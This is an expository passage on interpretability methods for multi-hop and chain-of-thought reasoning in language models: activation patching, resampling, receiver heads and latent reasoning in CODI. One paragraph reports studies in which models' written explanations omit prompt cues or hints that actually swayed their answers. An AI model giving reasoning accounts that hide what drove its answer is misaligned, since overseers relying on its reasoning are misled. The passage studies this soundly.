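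Intermediate results also appear at positions where a reader of the prompt would not expect them. The tree model stored partial paths at commas. In Biran and colleagues' data, the bridge entity was often readable at the last position too, and in three of the six models it appeared there later on average than the answer did. A researcher who had looked only at the last position in those models would have concluded that they computed the answer (Yoko Ono) before the bridge entity (John Lennon).

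Parallel routes make negative results hard to interpret. If the last position can get a node either by climbing or from a register token, blocking one route may change nothing. The routes can also differ in kind. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models recall many related facts at once in early layers, including facts that belong to later hops, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. The paper offers this as another explanation for back-patching, in which inserting a late state early makes the answer easier to recall, whether or not the model ran out of layers for the second hop. The success rate of back-patching alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

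Their main evidence comes from factual questions with two to four hops that the models answered correctly. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the first bridge entity was readable at the subject, and the first at which the answer was readable at the end of the prompt. Among questions where both were readable, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge entity in Llama 3 8B for 37 percent of two-hop questions, 46 percent of three-hop questions and 70 percent of four-hop questions. The exact shares are uncertain because output decoded from early layers is noisy and may contain common names by chance. Even after strict filtering, though, the answer still appeared before the bridge entity on average for four-hop questions.

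For two-hop questions in the same study, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. Averages like these can arise even if the order differs between questions. Suppose that in 63 of 100 questions the bridge appears at layer 5 and the answer at layer 14, and that in the other 37 the bridge appears at layer 6 and the answer at layer 3. The averages are 5.4 for the bridge and 9.9 for the answer. They suggest that the model finds the bridge first and the answer about five layers later, which isn't true of any of the 100 questions.

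Results for single prompts avoid this problem. A researcher can swap the bridge state in each question, record whether the answer changes to the one the new bridge implies, and average the layers separately for the questions where it does. The other questions may involve a shortcut or a bridge state stored elsewhere. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to repeat the swap at other positions, and at several positions together.

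## Reasoning steps spread over many token positions

Attention patterns, direct logit attribution and activation patching each explain one prediction at a time. A chain of thought consists of hundreds or thousands of predictions, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that writes out its intermediate results isn't necessarily easier to trace.

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils Ana has if she owns 3 boxes of 4 and then finds 1 more. It writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 1 = 13. The answer is" and predicts "13". Direct logit attribution would probably trace this prediction mostly to late heads that attend to the earlier "13", and patching those heads would confirm that the answer depends on them. Both results would be correct, but they would show only that the model copied the number, not how it did the addition several tokens earlier, at the second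 equals sign.

A simple way to check for copying is to change the written "13" to "14" and run the model again from there. If it now answers "14", it relied on the written result. If it still answers "13", it got the answer from another source, such as the "12 + 1" or the question itself.

Moving the analysis back to the second equals sign would explain how the model added 12 and 1, but not why it multiplied first. Tracing every prediction in the text isn't practical either. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning texts averaging 4,208 tokens, from a model with 1,920 attention heads. Patching every head once at every token of one such text would take about eight million runs.

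### Explaining the answer and explaining the text

A short formula separates the two parts of the problem:

p(answer | question) = Σ_text p(text | question) × p(answer | question, text)

The sum runs over every text the model might write. Tracing the final token explains the last factor, the probability of the answer given the text, but not p(text | question), the probability that the model writes that text.

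Suppose the model multiplies first in 70 percent of attempts at the pencil problem and then answers correctly 95 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent, it adds all the numbers and is right 10 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 70 percent. If removing a head makes the model multiply first only 35 percent of the time, accuracy falls to about 40 percent, even though each text still leads to the right answer as often as before. An experiment that keeps the text fixed would show no effect of this head on the answer.

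The text a model writes can therefore determine its answer without fully explaining what led to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which misleading cues in the prompt influenced models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. It also cites a 2026 analysis by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that hints a model never mentions can still affect its answer through the text it writes. In such a case, patching at the answer would trace it back to the text and could miss the hint.

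A researcher who changes an activation partway through a text must decide whether to keep the remaining words fixed or let the model write a new continuation. Keeping them fixed isolates the effect on the model's predictions of those words. A new continuation captures the whole effect, but sampling adds randomness and the new words no longer line up with the old ones.

### Lining up two runs

Swapping one name in the sentence about Mary and John leaves every other token in the same position, so each activation in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other. A run with written reasoning may be dozens of tokens longer than a run without it, so most positions in the longer run have no counterpart in the shorter one.

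In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) paired 677 school maths problems with versions that had different names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one in 28.8 to 45.1 percent of the pairs. For 60 of these failures per model, the researchers restored the original hidden states only at the positions where the two wordings differed. This recovered the right answer in 43 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B.

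Han and colleagues conclude that failures in Mistral and Qwen are spread across many layers. However, they examined only the prediction of the answer, and they acknowledge that the changed wording may also affect earlier reasoning steps. If the new wording led the model to write down a different calculation, restoring a few hidden states at the end might not correct the answer. The zero for Qwen is therefore only weak evidence about how computation is distributed across its layers.

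### Inserting activations from written reasoning

Dura and colleagues avoided the need for matching positions by copying activations from every position of a reasoning text to a single position in another run. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million parameters, and 32 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset. In the clean run, the prompt included a worked example with written steps, so the model wrote steps of its own. In the corrupted run, the example gave only an answer, and the model answered directly. Both examples contained the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers could compare the two runs at that phrase. The model solved 21 of the 32 problems with written steps and 10 without.

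For each token in the written reasoning, they took the output of each of the 336 heads, one at a time, and inserted it into the direct run at the position where the model predicts the answer. Each token took about 30 seconds on one graphics card, so a reasoning text of 60 tokens would take half an hour.

They used two metrics. The margin recovery ratio is the normalised score from ordinary patching, applied to the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full distributions over next tokens:

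JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693.

Patching one head at a time did not shift the output meaningfully towards that of the reasoning run. The researchers then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, numbers and punctuation, and averaged each head's effect within each group. They selected the three best heads for each group and inserted the outputs of all the selected heads, often about a dozen, at the same time. If a head was selected for several groups, they used its output from the group where it worked best.

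The researchers ran two controls. One inserted head outputs from the written reasoning for a different, randomly chosen problem, and the other inserted random numbers in place of real activations. For each control, they selected the heads again based on how well the inserted values worked.

| Inserted activations | Divergence from the reasoning run | Margin recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 | 0 |
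| From the same question | 0.2415 | 0.1780 |
| From another question | 0.2594 | 0.0962 |
| Random numbers | 0.4018 | −0.0032 |

Patching the heads together with activations from the same question removed 38 percent of the divergence and recovered 18 percent of the margin. These partial shifts overstate the effect the same heads would have on new problems, because the researchers selected and scored the heads with the same metric on the same question. With hundreds of candidates in each group, some will look helpful by chance. Choosing the heads on half of the problems and testing them on the other half would remove this bias.

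Activations from another question removed 33 percent of the divergence, nearly as much as those from the right one. They can't have contained the numbers needed for the answer, except by coincidence. Much of the change in the distribution must therefore come from something that different reasoning texts share, perhaps a stronger expectation of a number in a particular format. The margin is more informative. Its recovery fell by almost half when the activations came from another question, which suggests that some of the effect is specific to the problem.

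The random control makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of these heads would have the same effect. But it doesn't show that the activations have to come from reasoning, since activations from an ordinary story might also work better than random numbers. Using story activations would be a better control.

The reasoning run gave a wrong answer in 11 of the 32 problems, so a lower divergence may mean that the patch moved the model towards the wrong number. The researchers also measured only the first token of the answer. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the measurements can't show whether a patch that favours "1" moves the model towards 14 or 18.

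A deeper problem with moving activations between positions is that it shows that a vector can influence the answer at its new position, but not that the model uses this route. For example, a head's output at the word "friends" helps the model predict whatever follows "friends". In an ordinary run, the answer position never receives this vector directly. It receives what its own heads read from the stream at "friends", after their value and output matrices have transformed it.

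The method also doesn't separate a reasoning step from its result. Near the end of a text such as "3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 1 = 13.", the heads may already carry the finished answer, so their outputs could raise the logit of "13" without contributing to the multiplication or addition. Comparing activations from before and after the result first appears would help distinguish these cases.

### Removing the selected heads

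Dura and colleagues also set the selected heads' outputs to zero and counted how many problems the model still solved. The table shows the results for heads selected by divergence. In the last column, the prompt contained only the equation, such as "14 + 312 =".

| Heads removed | With written steps | Direct answer | Equation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 32 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected with the same question's activations | 0 | 4 | 3 |
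| Selected with random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Removing the selected heads cut the number of solved problems from 21 to 0, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less damage. But removing heads selected for their response to random numbers left only 4 problems solved, and with 32 problems, the difference between 4 and 0 could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that this control picks out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance, and the main method may partly do the same. Layer 14 was selected most often in every condition, including the random one.

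Removing the selected heads also damaged direct answers and plain arithmetic. In the written answers, the model sometimes left out "The answer is", mixed up the example with the question or garbled the numbers. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting several functions, not as a circuit for reasoning alone. I think this is the right reading. Zero ablation can break a model in ways unrelated to the task, which makes a narrower reading hard to justify.

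### Resampling a text sentence by sentence

Bogdan and colleagues worked with whole sentences instead of tokens and heads, and had the model rewrite the text. Their main model was DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. They repeated part of the work on an 8-billion-parameter Llama version. Both models are far larger than GPT-2 small and learned to write long reasoning before answering.

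They chose ten competition maths problems that the model solved in 25 to 75 percent of its attempts, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. To measure a sentence's importance, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They then compared the distributions of final answers between the two sets.

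Often the replacement means the same as the original, which makes an important sentence look unimportant. The researchers therefore counted only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning, as judged by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors:

importance of S = D_KL( answers when the replacement differs from S ‖ answers when S stays )

Suppose 80 of the 100 continuations that keep a sentence reach the right answer, and all the others reach the same wrong one. Of the 100 replacements, 60 are paraphrases, which lead to the right answer 48 times, and 40 differ in meaning and lead to it 12 times. Without the filter, the replacements' success rate is 60 percent, compared with 80 percent when the sentence is kept, and the divergence is 0.10. The filter keeps only the 40 replacements that differ in meaning, which lowers their success rate to 30 percent and raises the divergence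 to 0.58. If very few replacements differ in meaning, the filtered estimate becomes unreliable.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five hexadecimal digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead. It gets 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 bits. Sentence 13 sharply raised the expected accuracy of the continuations, which had been falling since sentence 6. The researchers list five alternatives the model wrote at this point. The two that proposed converting the whole number led to the right answer, and the other three led to wrong ones.

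An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This would not have shown that sentence 13 was important, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. Across the 20 texts, this forced-answer method ranked calculations as the most important kind of sentence. Resampling gave higher scores to sentences that make plans or express doubt, including those where the model goes back to reconsider something.

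These results are compatible. A forced answer depends on what the text already contains, so a calculation that produces a needed number has a large effect. Resampling also captures how a sentence changes what the model writes next. Once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, most of the calculations follow predictably, so resampling attributes their effect to the decision.

In the same data, writing one sentence makes another more likely. In a problem about counting the digits on a book's pages, the model finds that there are 89 more 4s than 8s. Writing this down made it 24 percentage points more likely to remark next on how large the difference seemed, and that remark made it 32 points more likely to propose going through every step again. A trace of the final token would not reveal these effects, because it would start from the finished text.

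### Receiver heads and attention suppression

Resampling requires about 100 continuations for each sentence, or about 14,400 for an average text. Bogdan and colleagues also looked for important sentences using attention weights, which take much less computation to obtain. For each head, they averaged the weights between every pair of sentences and calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out those closest to it.

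Some heads concentrated their attention on a few sentences far back in the text. The researchers call them receiver heads and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. The heads' kurtosis scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The 16 heads with the highest scores also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly selected heads. These 16 heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations.

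It is hard to show that these heads are necessary. The intact model solved 64.1 percent of a separate set of problems. Removing the top 256 receiver heads reduced this to 48.8 percent, while removing 256 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 52.7 percent, so the difference isn't clear. Removing 512 heads, over a quarter of the model's total, reduced it to 27.7 percent for receiver heads and 37.3 percent for other heads. That difference is statistically significant, but results from a model missing so many heads are weak evidence of what receiver heads do in an intact one.

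A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets. Later sentences share attention with more predecessors, which lowers their scores, but they are closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. The researchers found no sign that these effects explain their results, though they corrected for them only by leaving out nearby sentences.

The third measure uses attention knockout on a larger scale. Without changing the text, the researchers blocked every later token from attending to one sentence, in all heads and layers, and recorded how much the predictions changed in each later sentence. In the hexadecimal example, this linked the early doubt about "20 bits" to the sentence with the conflicting result of "19 bits", and also to the later explanation that leading zeros don't count. It also linked the "19 bits" sentence to the question of why the two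 results differ. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a whole sentence creates a state the model never encountered in training, so some of the changes may come from the unfamiliar state.

### How far the three measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues calculated rank correlations within each text and averaged them. The values for resampling and suppression come from pairs of sentences, while those for receiver heads use each sentence's average effect on later text.

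| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The agreement is consistent but weak. Suppression and resampling correlated positively in 19 of the 20 texts, which is unlikely to be chance. But a correlation of 0.20 means that the ranking by one measure explains only about 4 percent of the variation in the ranking by the other. The researchers consider the correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and the measures capture different things. The correlations are still too low for receiver heads to replace resampling as a way to save compute.

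We should expect some disagreement between suppression and resampling, because suppression measures how much the later words depend directly on a sentence, while resampling measures whether those words would have appeared without it. For example, once the model has written out the conversion to decimal, it may no longer need the sentence that proposed it, so suppressing that sentence changes little. But without the proposal, the model might never have written the conversion.

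The finding that plans and doubts matter more than calculations is better supported than any single sentence's score, because the Llama model showed the same pattern when measured by both resampling and receiver heads. But the finding comes from ten problems of intermediate difficulty, where changing the plan can easily change the answer. On problems the model always solves, hardly any sentence could affect the final answer.

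### Latent thoughts instead of words

A model can also take extra steps without writing them out. In a latent chain of thought, the model produces a vector at each step and feeds it back as the input for the next position, instead of a token. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies one such method, CODI, on a task with known intermediate results.

CODI trains one network in two modes. In teacher mode, the network writes out every intermediate result. In student mode, it reads a start marker, produces six latent vectors, reads an end marker and then predicts the answer at an answer marker. An additional training term penalizes differences between the student's and teacher's internal states just before the answer.

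People can't read latent positions, but these positions solve the problem of aligning one run with another. Every run has exactly six of them, so the second latent position in one run corresponds to the second in any other. They also contain no written result for the model to copy.

Liang and Pan's default network has three layers with two heads each and a residual stream of width 256. Its task is to process a list of numbers one at a time, starting with the first. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5:

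- 3 × 4 + 1 = 13
- 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16

The answer is 16, and 13 is the bridge state. At the six latent positions, the logit lens gave the correct bridge value an average probability of 0.359 to 0.709, depending on the position. With 50 possible values, guessing would give 0.02. Linear probes could also identify the bridge value at all six positions.

The last input, here 5, takes a different route, with several heads at the answer marker attending directly to it. A probe could identify this input at the answer marker with about 0.85 accuracy, but not at the latent positions. The network seems to compute 13 in the latent positions, retrieve the 5 separately and combine the two at the end.

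The answer marker depends on the latent part of the sequence. When the researchers used knockout to block the answer marker from attending to the start marker, the six latent positions and the end marker, accuracy on problems the network had previously solved fell from 100 to 3.8 percent.

### Patching the latent positions

For activation patching, Liang and Pan corrupted one input by doubling it, again keeping the remainder after division by 50. If the second input changes from 4 to 8, the bridge state becomes 3 × 8 + 1 = 25 and the answer becomes 26. Copying in the clean residual stream at the start marker, after the second layer, restored the right answer every time. Recovery was about 80 percent at the first latent position, about 70 percent in the earlier layers at the second, and zero at later latent positions.

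Corrupting the last input gave the opposite pattern. Patching the latent positions never restored the answer, while patching the answer marker after the second layer always did. This is strong evidence for the separate route, because patching the latent positions should have had some effect if they held a copy of the last input.

The researchers also swapped states between problems that had the same last input but different bridge states. For example, the inputs 2, 3 and 5 have bridge state 7 and answer 36. If the model uses the swapped state, its answer to the original problem should change from 16 to 36. The table compares the results with those of another knockout experiment, in which the answer marker could attend to only one position among the start marker, the latent positions and the end marker.

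| Position | Swap produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy if only this position is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

The start marker has a large effect in the swap but is almost useless as the only visible position. This makes sense because the network computes the six latent vectors from what comes before them, so changing the start marker changes all six, and the answer marker reads the result from them. The swap measures the start marker's total effect, and the knockout shows that hardly any of it is direct.

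The lens can read the bridge state at all six latent positions, yet patching the later ones restores nothing. This suggests that the later positions only hold a value the network has already used, which would be another case of information that is present but doesn't affect the answer. Liang and Pan similarly conclude that the late positions are no longer the main route to the answer.

But the knockout results show that some of these positions hold a usable copy. Accuracy was 94 percent with only the third latent position visible and 80 percent with only the fourth. Patching one of them leaves the corrupted value in the earlier latent positions, which the answer marker can also read. Patching may therefore fail because the earlier positions outweigh the restored one.

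Measuring only accuracy could hide such a contest. Suppose the answer marker reads three latent positions, and each adds 2 to the logit of the answer that its value implies. In the corrupted run, the wrong answer leads by 6. Restoring the third position cuts that lead to 2, which is a third of the way to the clean run's lead of 6 for the right answer. The network still gives the wrong answer, so the recovery in accuracy is zero. Measuring the logit difference, or patching several late positions together, would show whether this happens. The results establish that the answer normally doesn't depend on the late positions alone, but those positions may still affect it.

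### What happens beyond three hops

With a fourth input, the problem has three hops and two bridge states. For 3, 4, 5 and 6, the bridge states are 13 and 16, and the answer is 16 × 6 + 1 = 97, or 47 modulo 50. The lens showed the first bridge state early in the latent sequence and the second most clearly near the end marker. The patching results fitted this order. Restoring the early latent positions helped most after a change to either of the first two inputs, and restoring the end marker helped most after a change to the third. Most of the networks that Liang and Pan trained showed this pattern, though in some only the second bridge state was readable.

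In problems with four or more hops, the full chain of states was no longer readable. The lens and the probes reliably found only the last bridge state, or sometimes the last two, even with 31 hops. The final input still reached the answer marker by its separate route.

The chain's length doesn't seem to be limited by having too few latent positions. On 31-hop problems, the researchers tried 1 to 20 latent steps, 2 to 7 layers, and up to 8 heads per layer, but none of these changes reliably produced a longer chain. The trace of the last bridge state remained when they removed only the term that aligns the two modes, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's training. Learning to write the steps therefore seems to lead the network to represent them in latent form.

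### Why the modulus matters

The researchers then replaced the modulus, 50, with other numbers. When the modulus was prime, accuracy was very low and they could no longer find even the last bridge state with the lens. Their explanation is that with non-prime moduli, the network can often discard earlier inputs and still reach the answer.

With modulus 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 13 and 18 into 31. Eight other values become 31 too, so when the input is 10, the network only needs to represent which of five groups the current value belongs to. In general, an input x merges values in groups of d, where d is the greatest common divisor of x and the modulus. If the modulus is prime, d is 1 for every input used in the task, so no two values merge and every earlier step continues to matter.

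Merging is common with modulus 50, because 29 of the 49 possible inputs share a factor with 50 and merge at least some values. The chance that none of the last four inputs merges any values is (20/49)⁴, or about 3 percent. A network can therefore often reach the answer with a rough summary of the early inputs and an exact calculation of the last few steps.

The table gives accuracy on lists of up to 32 numbers for three-layer networks that write out their steps, use latent steps or answer directly. I ordered the moduli by CODI's accuracy.

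| Modulus | Written steps | CODI | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 = 2⁴ × 3 | 100% | 91.07% | 45.62% |
| 45 = 3² × 5 | 100% | 67.05% | 39.94% |
| 42 = 2 × 3 × 7 | 100% | 66.40% | 35.73% |
| 50 = 2 × 5² | 100% | 43.95% | 25.81% |
| 44 = 2² × 11 | 97.30% | 34.19% | 18.44% |
| 49 = 7² | 100% | 19.97% | 8.50% |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 93.60% | 16.74% | 5.93% |
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.67% | 5.44% |
| 43 (prime) | 28.66% | 8.59% | 5.31% |
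| 47 (prime) | 90.85% | 8.31% | 2.08% |

The results vary gradually across moduli more than they split sharply between primes and composites. The factors of 46, 2 and 23, help explain why it is almost as hard as a prime. Half of the inputs are even and merge values in pairs, but only an input of 23 can merge two values with different remainders after division by 23. The network must therefore track that remainder through almost every step, much as it would with a prime modulus.

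Merging doesn't explain all the variation in accuracy. The network that writes its steps scored 28.66 percent with modulus 43 and 100 percent with modulus 41, although no values merge in either case, so some of the variation must come from training. The lens finds no bridge state in the network with 8 percent accuracy, but that network has mostly failed to learn the task. The missing state is a sign of that failure, not evidence that the network reaches correct answers in a different way.

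Liang and Pan also tested the explanation without arithmetic. They gave CODI a fixed set of eight lookup tables, each mapping any of 50 states to another, and varied how many of the tables merge states. On long problems, the last bridge state was readable when some tables merged states, but not when none did. With merging tables, all the intermediate states in a four-hop problem were still readable, so the collapse doesn't always begin at the fourth hop.
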